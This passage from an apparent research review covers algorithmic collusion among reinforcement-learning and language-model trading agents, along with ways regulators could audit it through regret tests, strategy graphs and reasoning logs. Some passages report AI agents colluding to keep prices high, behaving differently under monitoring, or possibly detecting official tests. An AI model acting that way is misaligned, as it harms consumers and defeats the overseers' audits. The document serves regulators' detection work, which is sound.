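Goldstein considers experiments on algorithms more credible than experiments on people, because algorithms do not react to being in a laboratory. But this does not make the simulated market realistic, and the result on bubbles depends on how many momentum traders the researchers include.

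### Agents selling large positions

Restraint can be profitable outside informed speculation too. A fund that has to sell a large holding usually spreads the sale over time, because selling everything at once would depress the price. Traders call this optimal execution. If two funds are selling the same asset, each has a reason to sell before the other pushes the price down, and both would do better if neither hurried.

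Macrì and Lillo (2024) trained two agents on this problem and found that they often sold more slowly than the non-collusive benchmark. Koulouris and Campajola (2026) investigated why in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*. Macrì and Lillo's agents had experimented mostly around the cooperative schedule, which could have steered them towards it, so Koulouris and Campajola had their agents experiment evenly across all possible trades.

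Each agent has 100 units to sell over ten periods, and the price starts at 10. Each unit sold lowers the price for both agents by 0.002 in that period and by 0.001 in every later period. If the agents cooperate fully, both sell ten units every period, and each receives 13 less than the 1,000 its units would bring at the opening price. In the non-collusive benchmark, each sells about 19 units in the first period and about 4 in the last, and receives about 13.7 less than 1,000. Full cooperation therefore earns each agent only about 0.07% more.

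The study, from May 2026, compared agents with different amounts of information:

- Agents that had to commit to a whole schedule in advance learned the non-collusive one.
- Agents that saw the current price, their remaining holding and the time stayed close to it. Redesigning their neural network to give the price more weight made little lasting difference.
- Agents that also saw earlier prices and their own earlier trades often did better than the benchmark together. They ended up between the non-collusive and cooperative schedules, and training them for up to six times as long did not change this.

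The current price was not enough because many different sequences of sales can lead to it. Only the path of prices shows whether the other agent has been selling quickly. Similarly, Dou and colleagues' agents stopped colluding when they could not see the last price.

The May study also contains a result that the usual measure would count as collusive but that probably is not. In another version of the market, each agent's sales lowered the temporary price only for itself, so the non-collusive benchmark involves selling even faster at the start. Agents that committed to a schedule beat this benchmark. But they could not react to each other during the sale, so neither could punish the other. Their schedules were almost the same as the non-collusive benchmark for the original market.

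When Koulouris and Campajola fixed one agent to that schedule, the other learned to copy it instead of exploiting it. They conclude that the agents had too little information to learn the difference between the two markets, although the costs alone would have suggested collusion.

### A test that goes beyond profits

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, October 2026), by the same researchers, examines whether agents with memory punish each other. The researchers trained ten new pairs, using a method that lets an agent choose any quantity instead of picking from a list. In all ten pairs, both agents had lower costs than in the non-collusive benchmark.

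To find a deviation worth punishing, the researchers fixed one seller to the average schedule that the pairs had learned and trained a new agent against it. The new agent found a more profitable schedule, so the learned one could be exploited if the other side never reacted. The researchers then forced one agent in each original pair to make the first trade of this better schedule. From the second period on, both agents were free to choose their own trades.

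The other agent sold more than usual in periods 2 to 5 and less later on. This lowered the price while the deviating agent still had most of its holding to sell. To measure whether the reaction would deter a deviation, the researchers compared three costs for the deviating agent:

- C_B, its cost if it does not deviate
- C₀, its cost if it deviates and the other agent carries on as before
- C_R, its cost if it deviates and the other agent reacts.

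The gain from an unpunished deviation is G = C_B − C₀, and the loss from punishment is H = C_R − C₀. A deviation is unprofitable if H is larger than G. H was larger in all 10,000 comparisons, which covered ten pairs of agents, with each agent in a pair deviating in 500 test sales.

The number 10,000 overstates the evidence. The market had almost no random price movement and the trained agents made no random choices, so the 500 test sales within a pair were nearly identical. In effect there were ten independent results, each tested in both directions. All ten agree, which is still good evidence for this market.

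It is harder to tell whether the reaction was punishment or a sensible response to faster selling. On average, the reacting agent's own costs were about the same as if it had carried on as before. Koulouris and Campajola also tried thousands of small changes to its schedule and found some that would have earned it more while hurting the other agent less, so it was not choosing its most profitable reply. It might have learned to punish, or it might have learned a slightly poor reply that happened to be costly for its rival, and either would discourage a deviation.

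The researchers also check whether the punishing agent changed the timing of its sales enough to account for the loss. This second check provides no separate evidence, because they derive the required change mathematically from the condition that H is at least as large as G. Any case that passes the first check must therefore pass the second.

They also looked at when the deviation occurred naturally during training. It became more common until about episode 18,000 of 40,000 and then declined, as did the extra selling that followed it. We would expect this if agents tried the deviation, did worse as a result and gave it up. But the training method steadily reduced the agents' random experimentation over the first 30,000 episodes, which could explain much of the decline.

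Noise is the main obstacle to applying the result. The punishing agent changed its sales by only a few hundredths of a unit per period, out of a holding of 100. A change of 0.05 units moves the later price by 0.00005. The agents could respond to movements this small because nothing else was affecting the price. In a real market, ordinary trading would hide such movements, and Dou and colleagues' results suggest that punishment would then break down. Koulouris and Campajola list stronger noise, more agents and other deviations as questions for later work.

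Other researchers have simulated market makers, the firms that quote prices. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2023) study market makers that use Q-learning. Foscari and colleagues (2025) model a market maker facing a market taker, a trader who accepts the quoted prices, and Koulouris and Campajola's May study cites their paper among several reports of related outcomes in financial markets. A market maker that competes less keeps a wider gap between the prices at which it buys and sells, so investigators could look for restraint in quotes as well as in order sizes.

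### Language models in a double auction

In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. Many stock and commodity exchanges run this kind of auction continuously. The format is known for working well even with unskilled traders. Aldridge describes an experiment by Gode and Sunder (1993) in which traders bid at random, restricted only from making trades at a loss, and still captured nearly as much of the available gains as people did.

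In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used language models as the sellers in simulated double auctions. Sellers that could message each other were more likely to collude. The tendency to collude also varied between models and changed when the agents were under oversight or received urgent demands from a superior.

Gode and Sunder's result makes incompetence a less plausible explanation in this setting. If sellers miss many profitable trades, an investigator has reason to ask why they did worse than random bidders. But efficient trading does not rule out collusion, because sellers can also raise prices without losing many trades.

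Unlike the agents in the other experiments, these language models could send each other messages. Models that agree on a price in writing leave a record that people can read, and an investigator who has it may not need a forced-deviation test. Agents that collude without messages would leave no such record. Dou and colleagues' agents, for example, could learn about each other only through prices, so an investigator would have to reconstruct their collusion from thousands of small reactions.

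## The view that these profits are not collusion

Dou and colleagues call it collusion both when their trading agents punish one another and when the agents have merely learned to be too cautious. Some critics reject the word because nobody agreed to anything. Others think the agents have failed to learn how to compete, and that better or different software would remove the profits.

### Collusion without an agreement

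In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) counts 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in the Wharton paper's 44 pages. Brown writes that colluding means having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing. But the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent".

Dou and colleagues define collusion by what the agents do, but acknowledge that legal definitions usually emphasise intent. Economists already used "tacit collusion" for behaviour without an agreement, so Brown's objection applies to the whole field.

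Ordinary caution does not explain the profit gain (Δ), despite the claim in the column's title that this is just how markets work. Informed traders always hold back because large orders move the price against them, but the non-collusive benchmark already includes this caution. Suppose, as before, that an asset is worth 1 more than average and each unit bought raises the price by 0.002. Two speculators would have to buy 500 units in total to push the price up to the asset's value. In the non-collusive benchmark they buy 333, and agents with a profit gain of 0.75 buy about 292. Ordinary caution accounts for 167 of the 208 units these agents hold back, and the profit gain comes from holding back the other 41.

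The definition is still too broad for real traders. The benchmark assumes that speculators do not mind risk, but most fund managers do. Two managers who trade less because they fear large losses would earn more on average than the benchmark, and either could earn still more on average, at the other's expense, by trading more. They would meet the definition of collusion even if neither had thought about the other. An investigator would need a benchmark that accounts for the managers' attitude to risk.

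### High profits from poor learning

Abada and Lambin (2020) simulated algorithms that operate batteries to buy and sell power. The algorithms had access only to past market prices and their own payoffs, and quickly reached what looked like collusion. Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration could be the cause, which would make the collusion spurious. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) similarly describes simulated firms that never learn how profitable undercutting would be.

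Independent learners that rarely explore can also keep returning to high prices together, because their estimation errors persist and become correlated. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, list this among the competing explanations, citing work by Banchio and Mantegazza. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept that some algorithms reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design.

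Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined what Q-learners actually learn. They reduced the market from the 2020 pricing experiment to two prices, the non-collusive 1.47 and the joint-profit 1.92. Each seller then has only 16 possible strategies, so the researchers could classify every run. Both sellers ended up with the same equilibrium strategy in fewer than half of the 1,000 runs:

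| Strategy of both sellers | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Charge the high price if both charged the same price last time, otherwise the low one | 41% |
| Charge the high price until someone cuts, then the low one forever | 2.4% |
| Always charge the low price | 3.6% |
| Other combinations, not an equilibrium | 53% |

Only the strategies in the first two rows sustain high prices through punishment. They occurred in about 43% of runs, but both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. At least two-fifths of the high prices therefore came from sellers that had not reached a collusive equilibrium.

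Den Boer and colleagues also built an example in which the forced-deviation test gives a misleading result. Seller X charges the high price except just after it has undercut Y. Seller Y charges the high price except just after X has undercut it. If researchers force X to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. X loses from the cut if δ is above 0.27, so the reaction looks like successful punishment. But X never reacts when Y undercuts, so Y could earn 0.368 a period instead of 0.338 by always charging the low price, and has not discovered this.

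Forcing Y to cut as well would show the difference. The example therefore supports testing every seller in turn, as Koulouris and Campajola did with their selling agents, rather than abandoning the test.

A more damaging criticism is that the list of available prices can raise profits without any learning. Most of the 15 prices in the 2020 experiment lie above the non-collusive one. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two sellers picking from the list at random would each earn 0.280 a period, compared with 0.223 at the non-collusive price, which gives a Δ of about 0.5.

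The same calculation casts even more doubt on the profits of Dou and colleagues' traders as evidence of collusion. Their 15 order sizes run from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the non-collusive one. Two agents choosing among them at random would have a Δ of about 0.68 when there are many information-insensitive investors. In the quiet market, the trained agents reached 0.75, but Δ fell to zero when the researchers hid the last price, so those agents had clearly learned something. In the noisy market, the sceptics' explanation fits well, because the fast learners' Δ of 0.8 is not far from what agents that had learned nothing would earn.

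This view also suggests that giving sellers fuller feedback could bring prices down. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a comparison of Q-learners with full and partial feedback. With full feedback, a seller finds out after each period what every other price would have earned, and prices become competitive. With partial feedback, it learns only from the price it charged, and prices stay high.

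With full feedback, the unlucky trader described earlier would have kept its aggressive order. It gave up that order after two bad periods lowered the order's estimated value from 69.4 to 61.8, below the cautious order's 62.5. The cautious order's estimate had not fallen only because the agent did not use that order. The cautious order would have earned just 32.5 in each of the two periods, and updating both estimates would have lowered its estimate to 56.8.

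Dou and colleagues object that such learning requires a model of the market, and that the model may be wrong. In their market, though, an agent that already knows the price, the asset's value and its own order only needs to know how much an order moves the price, which trading firms routinely estimate.

### Millions of periods

Across all their experiments, Dou and colleagues' agents needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. What that means in practice depends on the length of a period. For an exchange that opens for six and a half hours on 252 days a year:

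| One period lasts | 20 million periods | 50 billion periods |
|---|---|---|
| A trading day | 79,000 years | 198 million years |
| A second | 3.4 years | 8,500 years |
| A millisecond | 5.6 trading hours | 8.5 years |

In the model, each period brings a new asset, new private information and a final payoff. Few markets provide all that in a millisecond, though that is long enough to send an order. For options that expire daily, the first row is a closer match. Agents like these could not learn to collude from live trading alone.

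Part of the delay comes from the experiment's design. At the main settings, half of the agents' choices were still random after 14 million periods. A firm could make exploration fade faster, but den Boer and colleagues found that this makes collusion much less common. In their two-price market, the share of runs with a collusive equilibrium fell from 46% to 16% when exploration faded ten times as fast, and to 1% when it faded a hundred times as fast.

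Punishing a rival's price cuts is not worthwhile as long as the rival still acts mostly at random. Once it becomes worthwhile, both sellers must happen to try the high price together several times before either learns its value. The chance of this was about 2% per period when the most common collusive strategy first became viable, and less than 0.01% by period 40,000.

The profits also arrive too late to matter to a firm that discounts future profits as heavily as the algorithm does. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, everything a seller earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1% to the present value of its profits, while the sellers in the 2020 experiment took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. A real firm is unlikely to value next second's profit 5% less than this second's, so δ is better understood as a software setting. But when den Boer and colleagues raised δ close to 1 in the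 two-price market, the collusive equilibria disappeared.

Firms could train their agents in a simulator instead. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes the exploration in these experiments as a "costless pre-game", because bad choices during training cost the sellers nothing. But collusion learned in training can fail when the agents meet unfamiliar rivals. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports a study in which collusion broke down when sellers moved from the training environment to the market. The same happened in the 2020 experiment, though its sellers recovered fairly quickly.

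This is a strong argument against collusion that depends on punishment, because agents learn to punish from their history with a particular rival. It is weaker against over-pruning bias, because an agent that ignores its rivals would still be cautious in the live market. Two firms that trained their agents separately in noisy simulators could earn collusive profits from the first day of live trading.

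The argument that Q-learning is too slow is also weaker for agents that start with knowledge of price wars, such as language models. Fish and colleagues' language models reached high prices within 300 periods, although they showed little sign of punishing each other.

The later, published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that competing sellers must use the same algorithm, start at the same moment, and share the same settings and price list. It concludes that so much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement. Dou and colleagues' results answer part of this, because in the quiet market, agents whose learning rates differed by up to a hundredfold still had a Δ between 0.3 and 0.8. But the agents were all Q-learners that started together, chose from the same orders and reduced their exploration on the same schedule.

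### Learning rules that compete

Nisan and Zerah proved in June 2026 that two sellers end up near the non-collusive price if both drop choices that have nearly always done worse than some alternative. In their proof, a very high price earns less than a somewhat lower one whatever the rival charges, so both sellers abandon it. Once that price is gone, the next-highest becomes a consistently bad choice, and so on downward. Sellers abandon prices that are too low in the same way.

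The theorem assumes two identical sellers, the demand formula from the 2020 experiment, and a finite list of prices that includes some above and some below the non-collusive price. It applies only to the long run and does not establish how long prices take to become competitive.

Nisan and Zerah compare several rules:

| Learning rule | What the learner tries to avoid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with foresight | Low profit now and later, added together | Can collude |
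| Minimising external regret | Earning less than the best single fixed price would have | Can collude, though some versions compete |
| Mean-based learning | Prices with a poor average record | Competes |
| Minimising internal (calibrated) regret | Earning less than if it had consistently replaced one price with another | Competes |

An example based on their proof shows how the two kinds of regret differ. Suppose two sellers have no costs, share a market of one unit per period, and have a non-collusive price of 2. Both charge 10 in nine periods out of ten and 90 in the tenth, so each earns an average of 9 per period. No single fixed price would have earned more than about 8.5 against this rival, so neither seller has any external regret. But each seller earned only 5 in the periods when it charged 10, and would have earned about 7 in those periods by charging 8. A seller that minimises internal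 regret would therefore undercut its rival.

Competition is also not guaranteed when only one seller uses such a rule. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that high prices can then arise without any threat of punishment, and disputes that they must indicate poor algorithms.

The theorem also does not carry over easily to noisy trading. In the noisy market, an agent whose rival buys 125 units earns more on average by buying 167 units than by buying 125. Because of the noise, however, the larger order earns more in only about 80% of periods. That is short of nearly every period, so a learner could satisfy the theorem's condition and still be too cautious. It would have to compare average profits to find that the larger order is better.

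### Market makers that undercut each other

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) report competition without collusion. Their market makers quote a buying price and a selling price on either side of a randomly moving mid-price, and quotes closer to the mid-price win a larger share of the orders. Agent A learned to profit in a market that another algorithm made deliberately difficult. Agent B1 learned to profit against a fixed copy of A, while agent B2 learned to reduce its opponent's profit.

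| Agents in the market | Average profit | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 506 | 4.96 |
| B1 alone | 437 | 4.19 |
| A and B1 | 193 and 275 | 4.62 |
| Two copies of B1 | 219 and 223 | 4.24 |
| B1 and B2 | 105 and 234 | 3.65 |

Wang and colleagues found no evidence that agents A and B1 colluded, because the two quoted differently and B1 took most of the trade. They suggest that the agents could not collude because they had no influence over the mid-price. But market makers profit from the spread, so they could collude without that influence.

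The study has no non-collusive or cartel benchmark and no forced-deviation test, and the agents did not learn against each other at the same time. The most revealing pair is the two copies of B1, which quoted almost the same prices. Their spread was slightly wider than when B1 was alone in the market, so customers gained nothing from the second firm. A firm that replaced its B1 with B2 would have earned 234 instead of about 221 and halved its rival's profit. That gain of 13 is weak evidence because it is smaller than the variation between test runs. If it is real, the pair meets half of Dou and colleagues' definition of collusion, because either firm could gain at the other's expense by competing harder.

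Punishment is an unlikely explanation, because the two copies of B1 could not see each other's quotes and had not trained together. More likely, B1 had never learned to compete with itself. The spread narrowed most against B2, whose only goal was to hurt its rival, but few trading firms would build such an agent.

### Harm or conduct

A mistake that all the agents share still costs other traders money. In Dou and colleagues' market, information-insensitive investors lose about the same extra amount whether the agents punish each other or are merely too cautious. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, quote the argument that high prices harm consumers whatever learning rule produces them, but they treat collusion as a narrower case, in which several firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices up.

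Harm alone is a poor test of wrongdoing, because two risk-averse human managers could cause the same loss. But harm is a good reason to investigate, and the remedy then depends on how the agents behaved. If the profit comes from learning errors, better learning removes most of it, as the slower, more accurate learning rate did in the noisy market. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator could also restore competition by intervening while the algorithms learn. Neither remedy reliably works on agents that have correctly learned that aggressive trading brings punishment. Hiding past prices stopped those agents in the simulation, but real markets need public prices.

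A firm can also choose to keep its agent's learning error. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) studies two players that each decide how much their Q-learner explores. In every equilibrium, both earn more than they would by competing. This shows that letting firms adjust their software need not correct the error. It does not show that real firms would keep poor learners, because the players could not switch to a different kind of algorithm and only long-run profits counted. Still, if a firm knows its agent is too cautious, sees the profits and leaves it alone, those profits are no longer just an accident.

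Hartline would hold each firm responsible for its own algorithm. The proposed test identifies sellers whose algorithms either make statistical mistakes or learn to retaliate, so a regulator would not have to prove which had happened, or that the firms had acted together.

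## The view that regulators should test the algorithm instead of the market

Hartline's test compares the prices a seller charged with other prices the same seller could have charged in the same conditions. If some consistent change in its prices would have earned the seller much more, the seller was not competing as hard as it could and fails the test. The test requires neither an estimate of the competitive price nor proof of punishment.

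Hartline and colleagues treat a seller as not colluding if it does the best it can for itself in each round, whatever its rivals do and however high prices are. A regulator rarely knows the seller's costs, so it cannot check this exactly. They therefore call a seller's conduct plausibly non-collusive if its prices would have been close to the best available for at least one cost in the range the regulator considers possible.

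This removes most of the identification problem. The regulator does not have to know why demand rose, what the rivals' costs were or what news had arrived, because the amount the seller would have sold at each price reflects all of this. Demand can change in any way from one round to the next. The only unknown fundamental is the seller's own cost, which the method assumes is constant.

### Calibrated regret

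Calibrated regret is the average amount per round that a seller with unit cost c would have gained from the best rule for replacing its prices:

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold in that round at price p. The rule σ replaces one price with another, such as 8 in place of 10. It can change different prices by different amounts, but it must make the same replacement every time the seller charged a given price.

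Suppose a seller can charge 6, 8 or 10, and an auditor knows what it would have sold at each price on four days:

| Day | Price charged | Sales at 6 | Sales at 8 | Sales at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80 | 65 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 80 | 55 | 40 |
| 3 | 8 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 70 | 50 | 20 |

The auditor groups the days by the price charged and works out the total profit from each alternative, first for a cost of 2 and then for a cost of 5:

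| Assumed cost | Days | Profit at 6 | Profit at 8 | Profit at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 2 (charged 10) | 640 | 720 | 640 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 (charged 8) | 560 | 600 | 320 |
| 5 | 1 and 2 (charged 10) | 160 | 360 | 400 |
| 5 | 3 and 4 (charged 8) | 140 | 300 | 200 |

If the cost is 2, the seller should have charged 8 on the first two days, which would have earned it 80 more. Its regret is 80/4 = 20 a day. If the cost is 5, the seller chose the best price every day and its regret is zero.

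The regulator sets a target r for acceptable regret. It takes the seller's lowest regret across all the costs it considers possible, adds a margin for estimation error, and passes the seller if the total is at most 2r. Suppose r is 4, so the limit is 8. If the regulator knows that the cost is between 1 and 3, the seller fails, because its regret is 10 even at a cost of 3. If the cost could be as high as 5, the seller passes as long as the error margin is no more than 8.

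The same calculation works for traders. In Dou and colleagues' market, the asset's value replaces the cost, and an order's effect on the price replaces demand. The value changes every period, but an auditor can look it up after the asset has expired. When two speculators have a profit gain (Δ) of 0.75, each buys about 146 units and earns 60.7 on average. Either could have earned 62.7 by buying 177, so each has a regret of about 2, or 3% of its profit. The regret is the same whether the agents punish each other or are too cautious, so this test, unlike the forced-deviation test, could catch both. It would also catch risk-averse fund managers, unless the auditor allowed for risk.

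### Estimating sales at other prices

A real auditor sees only how much the seller sold at the price it charged. The 2024 test therefore requires the seller's software to choose prices partly at random and to log the probability of each. Suppose the software charges 8 with a probability of 0.1 and sells 60 units when it does. The auditor records sales of 60/0.1 = 600 for each round at that price and zero for every other round. Over many rounds, these records average 60, the correct sales figure for a price of 8.

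The original test worked only if every price had some chance of being chosen in every round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, dropped this requirement because many sellers never use certain prices. For example, a shop may always charge 2.99 and never 3.00. For a price the seller had no chance of charging, the refined test assumes the highest sales the data allow. People do not buy more when the price goes up, so this is the number sold at the next lower price the seller did use. The regret calculated under this assumption is called pessimistic regret.

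The assumption makes little difference to the shop, which appears to have lost at most a cent per sale, but larger gaps matter more. Suppose the seller in the example could have charged 9 but never tried it. The auditor would assume that it could have sold as much at 9 as at 8. At a cost of 5, its regret would rise from zero to 45 a day, and the seller would fail the audit for lack of data. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think the seller should have to show that it is competing.

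The 2025 paper also strengthened the case for using calibrated regret instead of external regret, which compares a seller's earnings with what the best single fixed price would have earned. It proves that one seller can steer a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers then earn more than they would by competing, yet neither has any external regret in the long run. The 2024 paper's example of this problem required one seller to have private information about buyers.

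### How much data the test needs

Both versions of the test come with a number of rounds that is enough for a reliable result:

T ≥ 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

The seller chooses among k prices, the highest of which is p̄, and charges each price it uses with a probability of at least π. The regulator accepts a risk α of a wrong result. If the highest price is 1, r is 0.01 and α is 5%, the formula gives:

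| Number of prices | Minimum probability of each | Rounds needed | Time at one round per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 128 million | 4 years |
| 10 | 1% | 169 billion | 5,400 years |

A real audit might need fewer rounds, since the formula covers the worst case. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of rounds is large and say the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent transactions. Charging the rarer prices more often would shorten the audit but would also reduce the seller's profit.

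In a simulation, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. After a million rounds, the first seller's estimated regret under the refined test was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would fail the test if the regulator knew its cost, but pass if the regulator thought 0.3 was possible.

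That comparison leaves out the error margin. These sellers chose among 19 prices and experimented in only 1% of rounds, so the paper's formula would give a margin of about 150 at 95% confidence. No seller in this market could earn more than 0.95 in a round. The full test would therefore have failed any seller with such a record, including a perfectly competitive one.

Hartline and colleagues suggest narrowing the range of possible costs through a separate investigation of the seller and its market. They also suggest that outside suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the cost each client enters. This would help against an algorithm that colludes by itself, but not against a firm that enters a false cost.

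### Looking for punishment in the agent's policy

If a regulator can query a copy of each agent, it can examine how the agents would respond to situations that never occurred in the market. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose doing this with learning switched off. The auditor records the price each seller would charge after every possible combination of last period's prices. It then draws a strategy graph, with a point for each combination and an arrow to the combination that would follow. Every path in the graph eventually settles on one combination or cycles repeatedly through several.

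With two sellers and three prices (low, medium and high), the graph has nine points. In one competitive example, all nine lead directly to both sellers charging the low price, where they stay. In one collusive example, the resting point is both charging the high price. From any other combination, the sellers first go to the low price together and then return to the high one. This passage through low prices is the punishment, and it leaves a bottleneck in the graph:

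| | Competitive example | Collusive example |
|---|---|---|
| Points that lead directly to the resting point, including itself | 9 | 2 |
| Points whose path passes through the busiest bottleneck, including itself | 1 | 8 |
| Most steps needed to reach the resting point | 1 | 2 |

Eschenbaum and Meylahn found these differences by studying all 101 equilibria of the three-price game. They then looked for the same differences in 1,800 pairs of Q-learners that chose among 15 prices, with a discount factor δ between 0.1 and 0.95. The profit gain had a correlation of 0.67 with the size of the largest bottleneck, −0.67 with the number of direct routes to the resting point, and 0.57 with the average path length.

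These results are promising, but a correlation of 0.67 means that bottleneck size accounts for about 45% of the variation in the profit gain. Eschenbaum and Meylahn also do not propose a cutoff above which a regulator should suspect collusion, so nobody can yet say how many innocent sellers the method would flag or how many colluding ones it would miss.

The method is likely to make both kinds of error. When the researchers matched 500 pairs of sellers that had not trained together, the average profit gain was only 0.14, compared with 0.65 for sellers that had. But the paths from an average of 89 of the 224 points still passed through the largest bottleneck, and the bottleneck's size had almost no relation to profit gain among these pairs. The method also misses sellers that would punish a price cut by competing forever, because most of their graph then leads to the competitive price. In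 the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the researchers classed as competitive were of this kind, although Q-learners rarely learn such strategies.

The auditor needs to know what information each agent uses and to check that the copy is the version in the market. It does not need the code, the training data, or any estimate of demand or costs. There can also be too many questions to ask. With two sellers, 15 possible prices, and one period of price history, there are 225 combinations of past prices, but with four sellers and two periods there are about 2.6 billion.

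A bottleneck may not be evidence of punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) examined 1,024 pairs of trained Q-learners with learning switched off. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same resting point or cycle from all 225 combinations of starting prices. The sellers even reacted to a price rise as if they were being undercut. When the researchers forced one seller up to the monopoly price, the other cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average from a usual level of 1.78. They conclude that the sellers return to their usual prices after any disturbance and have not learned to punish cheating.

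The profits from cheating are stronger evidence than the reaction to a price rise, which is inconclusive because a punishment rule could apply to any unexpected price. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, in line with the 2020 experiment, but the best longer plan would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average, even after the rival's reaction. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the shortfall of only 0.2% in the 2020 experiment as the gain from changing one price and then carrying on as before. When they trained five pairs under rules closer to the original ones, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

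An auditor who knows demand and costs should therefore use access to the agents to calculate the most profitable deviation, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did. Without that knowledge, an auditor can use the graph to choose which sellers to investigate further.

### Four levels of access

| What the regulator can see | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | Screen for unusual prices and for changes after firms adopt software | Cannot separate collusion from costs and demand |
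| The agent's own records | Estimate calibrated regret | Needs a range of possible costs and very long records |
| Answers to queries | Draw a strategy graph or run a forced-deviation test on a copy | The copy may differ from the agent in the market |
| Code and training data | Repeat the training and look for deliberate collusion | Learned behaviour may not be visible in the code |

More access to an algorithm does not always give regulators better evidence. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* points out that a Q-learner's source code would reveal no intent to collude, because nobody programs the collusion. An agent could also detect an official test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Hartline and colleagues cite that case as a reason to prefer records from live use. Code is still useful for checking that an agent has no hidden test mode and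 that the regulator has the right version.

### Prompts and reasoning logs

Regulators testing a language-model agent can examine written evidence, including the firm's instructions and often the model's own reasoning, although the agent has no price table to inspect.

If a firm told its agent never to undercut a rival, that would be good evidence of what the firm wanted. Most instructions are harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues' agents earned close to the maximum joint profit after being told not to undermine profitability, an instruction any business might give.

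An instruction not to collude does not prove much either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements (2026)* reports tests of a small DeepSeek model in a two-seller market with a non-collusive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925:

| Instruction | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.669 | 0.44 |
| The same, with a warning that behaviour will be monitored | 1.619 | 0.28 |
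| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.19 |

The last instruction reduced the profit gain but raised the average price almost to the monopoly level. Like Lee's GPT-only sellers, the agents were pricing badly rather than competing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion (2026)*, which used other models, simply telling the agents to avoid collusion lowered prices, even without an explanation of how to avoid it.

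A regulator therefore cannot judge an instruction just by reading it. It should test the model in a copy of the market with and without the disputed sentence, and compare the prices.

Even an accurate reasoning log may contain nothing incriminating. *Faithful yet Collusive (2026)* compares the causes models give for their prices with those researchers can infer from the prices themselves. In markets with three sellers, OpenAI's GPT-5 explained its prices more accurately than the other models tested, yet it kept them above the non-collusive level. An agent might truthfully write that it matches a rival's price because doing so has been profitable. That describes tacit collusion, but a search for threats or agreements would not find it.

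*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), an audit of language-model traders, bases its conclusions about punishment on deviation tests and treats what the traders write as secondary evidence. Logs of that writing are more useful when investigators can edit them and see whether prices change, as Fish and colleagues did.

### High prices without threats

A ban on algorithms that punish their rivals would not guarantee competitive prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* studies markets in which one seller uses a no-regret learner and the other follows a fixed pattern without reacting to anything.

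Suppose two sellers have no costs and can charge any whole number up to 10. Each round, one buyer takes the cheaper offer. Competition would push the price down to about 1. Instead, seller B charges 4 in half the rounds and 10 in the other half, at random. Seller A could win every round by charging 3 and earn 3 a round. Charging 9 wins only half the rounds but earns 4.5 a round on average, so A learns to charge 9. B earns 2 a round on average, and buyers pay 6.5.

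Neither seller has threatened the other, and A is doing the best it can. B could earn 8 a round by always charging 8, but only until A learned to charge 7. The researchers prove that high prices arise whenever the first seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the second does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. The proof guarantees only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but their numerical results suggest at least 0.74 of it.

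This defeats a test that checks only for threats, but an audit of both sellers' regret would still catch it. With A charging 9, B would have earned 8 a round by replacing both of its prices with 8, so its calibrated regret is 6. B would therefore fail the audit, although A would pass. Hartline and colleagues make this argument in their 2025 paper, and it is convincing as long as the regulator audits every important seller.

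The audit would not reveal whether B was deliberately leading prices upward or just had bad software. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* acknowledges this limit and treats both cases as non-competitive. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because firms that want to maximise profit can easily obtain algorithms that pass the audit.

### Retraining, secrecy and links between agents

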